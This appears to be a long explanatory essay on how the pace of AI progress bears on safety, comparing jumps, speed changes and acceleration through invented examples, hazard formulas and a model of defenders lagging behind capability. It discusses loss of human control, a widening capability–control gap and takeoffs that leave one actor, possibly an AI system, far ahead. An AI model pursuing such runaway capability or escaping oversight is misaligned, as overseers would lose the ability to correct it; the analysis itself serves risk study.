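# Sudden change or sheer speed: which makes AI progress dangerous?

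## What do sudden, fast and accelerating progress mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable each year, and many researchers expect them to match people at most intellectual work and then far surpass them. The field of AI safety tries to ensure that such systems do what people intend and stay under human control. How hard that will be depends partly on how the systems improve. Some researchers worry most about sudden change. A new system could turn out far more capable than any before it, or the usual pace of progress could multiply within a few months, and nobody would be ready. Others worry about speed itself. Even smooth, predictable progress could be too fast for the people who have to test the systems, fix their faults and write rules for them.

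The two worries call for different plans. People who fear sudden progress will watch for breaks in the trend and keep precautions in reserve, but a smooth trend won't reassure people who fear speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reason that a slow transition to advanced AI would leave much more time for safety work than a fast one. They conclude that people with any influence over the pace should generally push for a slow transition, while safety researchers should aim today's work at a fast one, because so little would get done in that case that each extra piece would count for more. This advice is hard to apply without defining "slow" and "fast", which writers on AI have used to mean several different things.

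### Three paths to the same level

On a graph with calendar time along the bottom and capability up the side, *speed* is the steepness of the line, or the capability gained per unit of calendar time. In an invented example, AI starts at 0 on some capability scale and is at 60 four years later.

AI could rise from 0 to 60 points in four years on a steady path, gaining 15 points every year. It could also follow a kinked path, gaining 5 points a year for three years and then 45 in the fourth. The kink is a *change of speed*, and AI still passes through every level on the way up. On a jump path, capability again rises to 15 in three years, but then a single new system arrives at 55, after which progress resumes at 5 points a year and reaches 60. A *jump* is an abrupt gain in the level itself. It is naturally measured in years of progress at the earlier speed, so a gain of 40 points on a line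 that had been rising by 5 a year is an eight-year jump.

All three paths average 15 points a year, but AI spends very different amounts of time in the middle. Getting from 15 to 55 takes two years and eight months on the steady path, a little under eleven months on the kinked path, and no time at all on the jump path. Near the end of the third year, observers on the kinked and jump paths have identical records, from which neither can tell what comes next. An observer on the steady path has known the pace from the start, but had only one year to prepare for AI reaching 15, while the other two had three.

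*Acceleration* is a continuing rise in speed. If capability gains 6, 12, 18 and 24 points in successive years, it rises by 60 points in total, and the fourth year is four times as fast as the first, but neither the level nor the pace changes suddenly. If capability is C(t), speed is its first derivative, C′. A jump is a break in C, a change of speed is a break in C′ while C stays continuous, and acceleration means that C″ stays above zero for some time. Much of the literature uses "discontinuity" for both jumps and changes of speed, which is unfortunate because the two leave people with very different amounts of time to respond.

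### A yardstick for real systems

For actual AI models, the most convenient vertical axis is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) to give each model one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Linking many benchmarks can cover a longer period, because models begin to make progress on newer tests around the time they get nearly everything right on older ones.

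The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Take α_b = 1. A model exactly at the benchmark's level of difficulty should score 50%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores together.

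The scale's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. In data of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. The rate for models without that feature was 6 points a year. A fit that begins in April 2024 gives about 15, a convenient round figure. At 15 points a year, one point represents about 24 days of progress, and a model 30 points above the trend would be a two-year jump.

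### Accelerating on which axis?

Another popular measure comes from METR, a group that tests how well AI systems work on their own. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the index was new, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation held exactly, a gain of 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, or an eightfold increase. A horizon of one hour would grow to 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. The index would rise by the same 15 points each year, while the horizon would rise by 7 hours, then 56, then 448. The same progress would therefore count as accelerating when measured in hours but not when measured in index points.

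A quantity that doubles every d years follows y = a·2^(t/d). Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + (t/d)·log 2, which is a straight line in t. The quantity's graph is therefore also straight on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before it checks for acceleration. An exponential curve on that axis would mean that the doublings come closer and closer together, which mathematicians call double-exponential growth.

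*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no axis is the right one, and treats the straight index line and the steep horizon curve as essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. According to the essay, if hours were the true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5. That is hard to believe. The even spacing of the index also rests on an assumption, because the logistic curve determines how many units of capability separate a score of 27% from one of 88%, much as the bell curve determines how far apart two IQ scores lie.

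I̶t̶ 

does not follow that every claim about pace is arbitrary. Stretch the axis with a smooth increasing function f, and acceleration on the new axis becomes f″(C)·C′² + f′(C)·C″. The right choice of f can conjure acceleration out of a steady line, or flatten it away. Breaks are tougher. No smooth stretching will close a gap or straighten a corner, so a jump stays a jump and a change of speed stays a change of speed (the size of a jump in years still depends on how one extends the old trend). The remaining trouble lies in the tests. Benchmark designers keep replacing them as models improve, and a switch at the wrong moment could put a corner into the record that the models' real abilities never had.

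### Takeoff, and the trouble with "slow"

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. This could happen through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI, the better systems do that research faster, and the resulting acceleration sustains itself for a time. Suppose that a gain of 15 index points takes twelve months, the next 15 points take six, and each later gain of 15 takes half as long as the one before. The total time would never exceed twenty-four months, however many gains were added, though in practice some physical limit would stop the process. If instead each advance makes the next one so much harder that, even with AI's help, the second 15 points take thirteen months and the third 15 take fourteen, AI still helps to improve AI, but progress slows down.

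The best-known definition of a slow takeoff is economic. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of roughly 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and so comes first, and that slightly worse versions of very powerful AI would already transform the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

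Everything this definition describes is fast by ordinary standards. If the one-year doubling comes right after the four-year one, world output quadruples in five years. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA cites Christiano's comparison with an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. If the original lasted about 150 years, the repeat would take between 18 months and 15 years.

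*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a slow takeoff may begin and end sooner than a fast one. When progress is smooth, developers start using moderately capable AI for AI research early, and each generation helps the next arrive sooner. When progress is sharp, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end, so progress before the jump continues at its old pace. The essay proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", so that officials don't assume "slow" means they have extra years.

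Some replies to the essay argue that the substitutes are little better. "Smooth" still sounds like something ordinary people could keep up with. Any pair of opposites also hides how long the takeoff lasts, which is what matters. One person calls a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, another if it lasts more than six months, so these replies recommend naming a start and an end and giving the number of months between them. Another reply compares how fast AI improves with how fast people's understanding of it does. Smooth progress will feel sudden if people don't learn from each generation of AI how to handle the next. If they do learn, a pace that would overwhelm them today might be manageable by the time it arrives.

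Christiano's test also has a weakness, because it measures AI by its effect on the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI develops gradually but is too small a part of the economy for its effect to show until very late. Suppose AI accounts for one ten-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After three years, total output is up by only 19%, and AI is still less than a tenth of it. Output then grows by 78% in the fourth year and more than fivefold in the fifth. The first one-year doubling begins shortly after the third year, before any four-year doubling is complete. Christiano's test therefore counts this as a fast takeoff, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

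### Properties that come apart

One scheme from the AI safety literature clears up much of this by separating three questions: whether progress breaks with its earlier trend, how steep the curve is, and how much clock time passes. Clock time differs from steepness because it also depends on the distance to cover. At 15 index points a year, people have two years to respond if the first alarming model comes 30 points before the first really dangerous one, but four months if it comes 5 points before.

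Speed and suddenness matter for different reasons. Whether people have time to react depends mostly on how fast AI progresses, although capable AI assistants could help them do more each month. A sudden break matters more for whether one developer can get too far ahead for others to catch up. Even without a break, a short takeoff might be enough for that, since a company can keep its work secret for a few months. But a break may also help people notice the danger. It can alert them, though perhaps late, while they may get used to changes that come gradually over many years.

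The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls a takeoff fast if it is very rapid, and discontinuous if it is much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted. Both the kinked path and the jump path count as discontinuous under this definition. He also defines a concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor (possibly an AI system itself) with far more powerful AI than anyone else has. Finally, he distinguishes an intelligence explosion, which needs only a feedback loop somewhere in AI development as a whole, from recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system keeps improving itself.

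A thought experiment in the replies to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* shows that these properties need not occur together. Imagine that developers can build AI far beyond human ability by training larger models, with no new ideas. This takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, while AI good enough to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. For many years nobody can afford either, so takeoff comes late. Once developers can afford the economy-transforming AI, they need only a little over three times as much computation to go far beyond human ability, and they might get there in a year. This takeoff is fast, but it is also continuous, because every model along the way fits the earlier trend. It requires more chips but no feedback from AI to AI research, and if several companies can buy the chips, no single company has to end up ahead. On the jump path, by contrast, progress is slow before and after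 one sudden change. Carlsmith thinks that each item on his list can make an important difference to the danger, but he assumes none of them in his own argument because he believes serious risks can arise without any of them.

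## Does going faster raise the risk by itself?

Suppose AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in 18 months instead of 36, at a steady pace in both cases. The faster transition may well be more dangerous, as most people would guess, but this needs an argument because some dangers grow with the length of the transition.

### Danger by the month and danger by the step

Much of the literature starts from a distinction between state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it grows the longer the situation lasts. Asteroid impact is a state risk, because an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next hundred years than in the next ten. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation. Some writers call this a "transition risk", a term that *A simple model of AGI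 deployment risk* attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns the distinction into a formula for the risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. *State hazard* is the danger of keeping a model of a certain capability in use, since every extra month gives it more chances to do things its developers didn't intend. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares the two to a climbing expedition, where each day spent high up carries some danger and so does each stretch climbed.

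A hazard here is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), in this case about 11%. Gan's formula is

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that outdoes the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task). A model at level F has a state hazard of h(F). The step hazard per unit of capability gained is k(F), and multiplying it by speed gives a hazard per month. S is *safety knowledge*, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. Each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the hazard at a given capability and speed.

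### Slowing down without learning anything

Set S to zero throughout, so that nobody learns anything about safety. In a short time dt, the hazard that accumulates is

h(F) dt + k(F) × speed × dt

Speed multiplied by time is the capability gained in that time, dF. The second part is therefore k(F) dF, and the clock has dropped out of it. In the first part, a gain of dF takes a time of dF/speed. Adding up all the small gains between F = 0 and F = 1 gives the cumulative hazard:

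H = ∫ h(F)/speed dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Speed appears only in the denominator of the first integral. To see why, suppose we divide the journey into a hundred equal gains in capability. At half the speed, each gain takes twice as long, so everyone lives with each level of AI for twice as long and the state hazard doubles. The step hazard doesn't change, because there are still a hundred gains and each is as risky as before. Slowing down therefore increases the total risk. Gan proves that this is still true if safety research produces only a very small amount of knowledge.

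This result depends on the danger ending at F = 1. Gan assumes this in the baseline, for example because an AI at that level, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. If the strongest model stays dangerous, the case for hurrying weakens a lot. Over a fixed ten years, for example, a developer who reaches F = 1 sooner spends more of that time with the most dangerous model.

### What learning changes

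These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. State hazard is 0.01 a month at every level of capability, step hazard totals 0.30 over the whole journey, and progress is steady. With no learning, an 18-month journey has a cumulative hazard of 18 × 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.48, which gives a 38% probability of catastrophe. A 36-month journey has a cumulative hazard of 36 × 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.66, which gives a 48% probability.

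Now let safety knowledge halve the hazard every d months. For a journey of T months, the sum becomes

H = (0.01 + 0.30/T) × (1 − 2^(−T/d)) × d/ln 2

and the probabilities are these:

| Safety knowledge | 18-month journey | 36-month journey |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 38% | 48% |
| Hazard halves every 12 months | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Hazard halves every 6 months | 18.3% | 14.5% |

With a halving every 12 months, the slower journey is slightly safer. Its state hazard is higher (0.151 against 0.112), but its step hazard is lower (0.126 against 0.187) because developers take most of the steps later, when they know more. The two journeys are equally dangerous if the halving takes about 16 months, and the fast journey is safer if it takes longer.

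On the table's diagonal, an 18-month journey with a halving every 6 months and a 36-month journey with a halving every 12 both contain three halvings. Researchers have therefore learned the same amount by the time AI reaches any given level, and the faster journey is much less risky, at 18.3% against 24.2%. So by this accounting, speed does harm by reducing how much people learn per unit of capability. If people learn at a fixed rate per month, doubling the speed halves what they know at each level. If knowledge grows with capability, say because better models do most of the safety research, going faster doesn't reduce what people know at each level.

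Which of these is closer to the truth is an empirical question that has been badly neglected. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan also cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who believes that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they did with those of a few years ago. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show which row of the table applies. It could even be an argument for speed, if the gain comes from better models rather than from the extra time.

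### The case for hurrying through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care only about humanity's long-term survival should often welcome faster technological progress. Their argument covers all technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. They first consider only state risk, where the hazard depends on the technology level and is always above zero. Adding up this hazard over the whole future gives an integral of hazard divided by speed, the same as the first integral in Gan's sum.

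If the total hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, with or without a burst of faster progress. If the total is finite, because technology eventually makes the world safe, a burst of speed reduces it. A jump is the extreme case, since the world spends no time at the levels it skips. In the paper's example, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points. People who lived through such a leap might well see the hazard go up and conclude that the leap had made them less safe, but in this model they would be wrong. Stopping progress altogether would eventually be fatal, just as a world that kept repeating the century since 1924 would presumably destroy itself in one of the repetitions.

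All this assumes that a safe future lies ahead. They expect one because people are getting richer. As people's wealth grows, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economists' curve that shows pollution rising and then falling as countries develop. In their simulation, which starts in 1949 and uses numbers chosen partly to make the pattern clear, the hazard begins to fall after about a hundred years.

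The result also needs everything that affects the hazard to speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the counterexample themselves. Let the hazard be A × x, where A is technology that makes the world more dangerous, and x stands for policies and tools that improve with the calendar alone, as (1 + t)^(−2). If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk comes to 2 and humanity survives with a probability of about 14%. Speed A up to (1 + t)^1.5 while x keeps to its old schedule, and the cumulative risk is infinite. (The exponents are only examples; any pair on either side of 1 will do.)

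The worry about AI looks a lot more like this counterexample than like the main theorem. Capabilities speed up, while testing, regulation and much of safety research take as long as they take. Here x plays the part of e^(−S) in Gan's formula, as protection that comes with time. I̶n̶ 

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another case where speeding up doesn't help. If AI runs the world and nobody reduces the risk, faster growth raises the extinction hazard. In one version, the hazard rises with consumption towards a limit and never falls, so faster growth can't make a safe period arrive sooner.

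### When speed is dangerous in its own right

Gan makes step hazard exactly proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard from new technology rise with speed to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, as in a model by the economist Charles Jones. Going faster then brings the risk forward without changing the total for a given number of advances. If ζ is below 1, advances are safer when they come close together, and if it is above 1, they are more dangerous, so speed raises the total risk even when there is nothing to learn.

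In the invented example, suppose ζ is 2, so that doubling the speed quadruples the step hazard per month, and keep the total step hazard at 0.30 for the 36-month journey. The 18-month journey takes half as many months at four times the monthly step hazard, so its total is 0.60. Without any learning, its probability of catastrophe is now 54%, against 48% for the slow one. Step hazard could plausibly rise this way if the same few evaluators had to check two new models at once, or if two half-understood systems interacted. But neither Gan nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure ζ for AI.

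But if the government already balances consumption against safety optimally, a brief acceleration reduces risk unless ζ exceeds a higher threshold, which is 5 with the values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. This is partly because some safety measures cover everything at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works equally well however many biological experiments are going on, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula gives too much weight to the first kind of measure. They also grant that without good policy the benefit may shrink or even turn into harm. That is a large concession for AI, since the people who worry about speed mostly doubt that policy will keep up.

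In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) keep their broad conclusion that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate can be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but that it stays positive as long as any state risk exists. This is an argument against stagnation, but it leaves open whether the current pace of AI is above or below the safest one.

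### How long is it worth waiting?

The case for going faster also depends on what else might go wrong before advanced AI arrives. According to the summary of his 2014 book in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. This was one reason he didn't welcome fast progress in computer hardware.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours speed much more, largely because he asks what is best for people alive today. For them, the state risk of waiting includes dying of old age and disease, as 170,000 people do every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would keep everyone's risk of death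 at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom also considers delaying a launch to make it safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. People with an average of 40 years left face a risk of death of about 2.5% a year. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk, P, by more than about 0.025 × (1 − P), minus a small correction for the life people enjoy while they wait. If the launch risk is 20%, safety work has to lower it by a little under 2 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

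Suppose, again as an illustration, that the risk starts at 20%. If safety work halves it every seven years, the best wait before launch is less than three months. If the halving takes two years, the best wait is a little over three years, and if it takes one month, the best wait is six months. The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, a pattern Bostrom also finds in his fuller models. Very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

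These waits are short because they count the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would leave those deaths out and count only existential risk. Bostrom credits the physicist Damon Binder with a simple rule for this case, which is to wait until the proportional yearly improvement in the chance of a safe launch falls to the level of the background hazard. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's background figure of 0.1% a year, and a launch risk that starts at 20% and halves every two years, the best wait grows from three years to about twelve. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder expresses surprise at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

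Bostrom also separates the time before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can) from the time after. Before AGI, safety researchers have to practise on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it in a controlled setting and use it to help with their research. He therefore expects rapid safety progress over the first weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. For many cases he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then pausing for a while before deploying it widely. This is consistent with the table above, since a pause is most useful when researchers learn the most per month. He doesn't want the pause to last long, partly because systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make new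 bioweapons.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself says the paper covers only part of the question. In the preface to the online version, he writes that he originally planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk too, but set that aside and may never get to it. His short waits therefore don't show which pace gives humanity the best chance of survival. The twelve years in the illustration suggest that the answer could be quite different, though that figure too rests on an invented rate of safety progress.

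### A jump looks safe in this accounting

Gan's formula has a term for speed but none for suddenness. On the earlier 36-month journey, where safety knowledge halves the hazard every 12 months, steady progress gave a 24.2% probability of catastrophe. If capability instead stands still for the whole 36 months and then jumps from 0 to 1 in a single day, the state hazard is still 0.151. But the entire step hazard of 0.30 now comes at the end, when knowledge has already cut it to an eighth, so it adds only 0.0375. The probability of catastrophe drops to 17%. By this measure, a leap straight from the weakest model to the strongest is safer than a gradual climb over the same period, which is a good reason to be suspicious of how the formula counts risk.

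One assumption behind this result is that knowledge about one model applies fully to a more capable one. Researchers spent all three years studying the model at F = 0, and the formula gives everything they learned its full value for the model at F = 1, which they had never seen. Gan also considers a version in which knowledge loses value as capability rises, but a given gain in capability still reduces that value by the same share whether it takes a year or a day.

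In the formula, safeguards also take effect immediately, because S lowers the hazard as soon as anyone learns something. Real developers have to turn a finding into a safeguard, test it on the model and put it in place. If that takes six months, safeguards on the steady 36-month path always lag the newest model by a sixth of the total progress, while on the day after the jump they lag by all of it.

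## Does a change of speed add a danger that steady speed lacks?

In a November 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people in AI safety spend too much time on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. He agrees that a sudden leap to godlike abilities would be a very big deal, but he finds it "not obvious" why it would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way, or even how anyone would tell the two apart. In three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. At the present rate, he expects AI to outdo people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He made the same point in September in his introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post by the futurist Ramez Naam, writing that the AI of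 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027.

This argument is mainly about where progress ends. If steady and sudden progress both lead to AI far beyond human ability, both bring whatever dangers such AI has. The argument is less convincing about the period before that, and Smith himself supplies the reason. He grants that alignment research (work on getting AI to do what people intend) might catch up if progress is steady and people slow it down, but he thinks sudden, ever-faster progress would leave it behind immediately. He makes this point to show that slowing AI down can't deal with an explosion, but it also means that the two kinds of progress aren't equally dangerous from the standpoint of people trying to make AI safe.

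In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that acceleration matters for a different reason, because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. But that is a reason to care about speed, not acceleration. If AI gains 30 points this year, the risks grow by 30 points' worth, whether last year's gain was 15 or 30. Any danger that comes from the change itself has to depend on what people expected before it.

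### Defenders who react

A simple model can separate the danger of steady speed from the danger of a change in speed. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. "Defenders" are everyone who protects people from AI's dangers, such as evaluators, security engineers and lawmakers. The *response lag*, L, is the time they need to turn what they know into working safeguards. The *gap* is the distance between AI's current capability and the highest level that existing safeguards can handle.

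Some defenders start work on a safeguard only when they see the capability that calls for it. Today's safeguards then fit the AI of one lag ago:

gap = C(t) − C(t − L)

When progress is steady, the gap between models and safeguards equals the speed times the lag, L. With a lag of eight months, the gap is 10 index points at 15 points a year and 20 at 30 points a year. It doesn't grow over time, because the safeguards improve as fast as the models do, eight months later. Halving either the speed or the lag would halve the gap. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes Amodei's proposal to slow AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". That proposal makes most sense when progress is steady.

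If speed suddenly doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the gap widens from 10 points to 20 over the next eight months and then stays there. These defenders are never worse off than if AI had always gained 30 points a year. So for people who only react, Smith is right about changes of speed, but not about jumps. At 15 points a year, a 10-point jump doubles the gap to 20 points overnight, and it stays at 20 until the first safeguards for the new level arrive eight months later.

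### Defenders who forecast

Other defenders look ahead. They take the level of the newest model, add the progress they expect during the lag, and build safeguards for the result:

gap = C(t) − [C(t − L) + expected speed × L]

The gap is now the error in a forecast made one lag earlier. Steady progress leaves no gap, whether the rate is 15 or 30 points a year.

Suppose the speed then doubles from 15 to 30 points a year without warning. For eight months, every safeguard that arrives was designed for the old pace, so AI pulls ahead by 1.25 points a month until the gap is 10 points. The gap then stops growing, because defenders start each forecast from the level they can see, but it stays at 10 as long as they expect 15 points a year. If they take a year to accept the new pace, the first safeguards designed for it arrive 20 months after the change. If AI had always gained 30 points a year, the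 same defenders would have had no gap during those 20 months.

A jump opens a gap of its own size at once. After a 10-point jump the gap is 10 points for eight months, provided that people correctly treat it as a one-off. Surprisingly, the change of speed can do more harm. Multiplying the size of each gap by its duration gives 6.7 point-years of exposure for the jump, but 13.3 for the doubling that takes a year to recognise. The two are equal if recognition takes four months. (This way of counting treats a large, short gap as no worse than a small, long one, which is doubtful if a single bad month can do permanent damage.)

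Acceleration is different again. If speed rises by *a* points a year every year, AI gains speed × L + ½ × a × L² during one lag. Defenders who extend the current speed in a straight line allow only for the first part, so they are always short by

gap = ½ × a × L²

With a = 15 and a lag of eight months, the gap is 3.3 points. It stays that size even though AI gets faster every year. Defenders who only react fall another 10 points behind each year.

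| Path | Gap if defenders only react | Gap if defenders forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 15 points a year | 10 | 0 |
| Steady, 30 points a year | 20 | 0 |
| Speed doubles from 15 to 30 | Grows from 10 to 20, then stays | Grows from 0 to 10, closes 8 months after recognition |
| 10-point jump, otherwise 15 a year | 20 for 8 months, then 10 | 10 for 8 months, then 0 |
| Speed rises by 15 every year | Grows by 10 every year | 3.3, lasting |

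In the acceleration formula, the gap grows with the square of the lag, so a slow response leaves a much larger gap than a quick one. With a = 15, a fix that takes one month leaves a gap of about 0.05 points, and a law that takes two years leaves a gap of 30 points.

Defenders could also include acceleration in their forecasts, but they would have to estimate it accurately. If speed rises by 20 points a year each year and they assume 15, their three-year forecast will be 22.5 points too low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, that small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences in when things happen. He therefore rejects plans that fail if superintelligence arrives before the end of 2027, as well as plans that fail if it arrives later.

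An intelligence explosion is the hardest case for forecasters. In the earlier example, where each gain of 15 points takes half as long as the one before, defenders who have an eight-month lag and assume the current speed will continue are 7.5 points short at month 21. They are 19 points short six weeks later, and 32 points short about three weeks after that. Their shortfall would not grow like this under Smith's steady progress.

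### Gaps that grow without becoming dangerous

Steady progress can also open a growing gap, if the defenders improve more slowly than AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability–control gap, G, as AI's consequential capabilities minus the combined ability of developers, institutions and governments to keep them in check. It follows directly that

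if C_AI′ > C_control′, then G′ > 0

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control does, and no jump or explosion is needed.

They warn that a growing gap need not be a large one, which people who use this kind of argument often forget. Suppose that safeguards could handle AI 10 points more capable than today's, and that they improve by 14 points a year while AI gains 15. The margin lasts ten years. If AI's speed doubles to 30 points a year and the safeguards keep their old pace, it lasts seven and a half months. But a constant gap may be unsafe from the start. Defenders who only react to AI that gains 15 points a year are always 10 points behind, and the model doesn't show whether a gap of that size is tolerable.

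Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that nobody has a common scale for capability and control, and that an overall score could hide a fatal weakness in one area behind improvements in others. This criticism also applies to the response-lag model, which measures safeguards on the same scale as AI, as if one number could cover both hacking and job losses. The model is useful for comparing how gaps open and close, but it can't estimate their actual size.

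Margins blur the line between reacting and forecasting. Engineers who always build safeguards 10 points stronger than the newest model requires may never have made a forecast, but at an eight-month lag they are in the same position as forecasters who expect 15 points of progress a year. Their safeguards are strong enough at that speed and 10 points too weak at twice that speed. The engineers may also be slower than the forecasters to correct their assumption, since nobody wrote it down.

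### How long people take to notice

How long a gap lasts after a change of speed depends on how quickly people recognise the new trend, and the record so far isn't encouraging. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. More than a year had therefore passed before this outside measurement of the change. METR's investigation took only 11 weeks of that time, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published somewhat lower estimates of the speedup a little earlier.

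During the first months of the acceleration, many people were asking whether AI was slowing down. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* reported in December 2025 that much of the year's debate had been about this question. The biggest advances were in agents that write software, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. Ordinary ChatGPT users had little use for better models because the existing ones already answered their questions well enough. The article warned that people who can't appreciate the pace of AI can't prepare for it.

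Specialists did only slightly better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had already been improving faster for about four months when that report came out, although it thinks that causes other than AI's own help played a large part at first. METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration either, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

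A change of speed is hard to recognize partly because its effect starts small. Two months after progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, AI is only 2.5 points above the old line, which might just be one good release. Even a larger departure can be ambiguous. Thezvi notes that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single step up at Claude Mythos and no change of pace. Only the scores of unreleased models ruled this out. Defenders should raise their forecasts once after a single step, but they have to keep raising them after a change of speed.

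The new trend was still uncertain a year later. METR said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds the caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the model, defenders who plan for a doubling end up 10 points short if the true multiple is 3. If it is 1.3, they have prepared for 7 points more than they needed, which is wasteful but much less serious.

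### Laws, patches, tests and jobs

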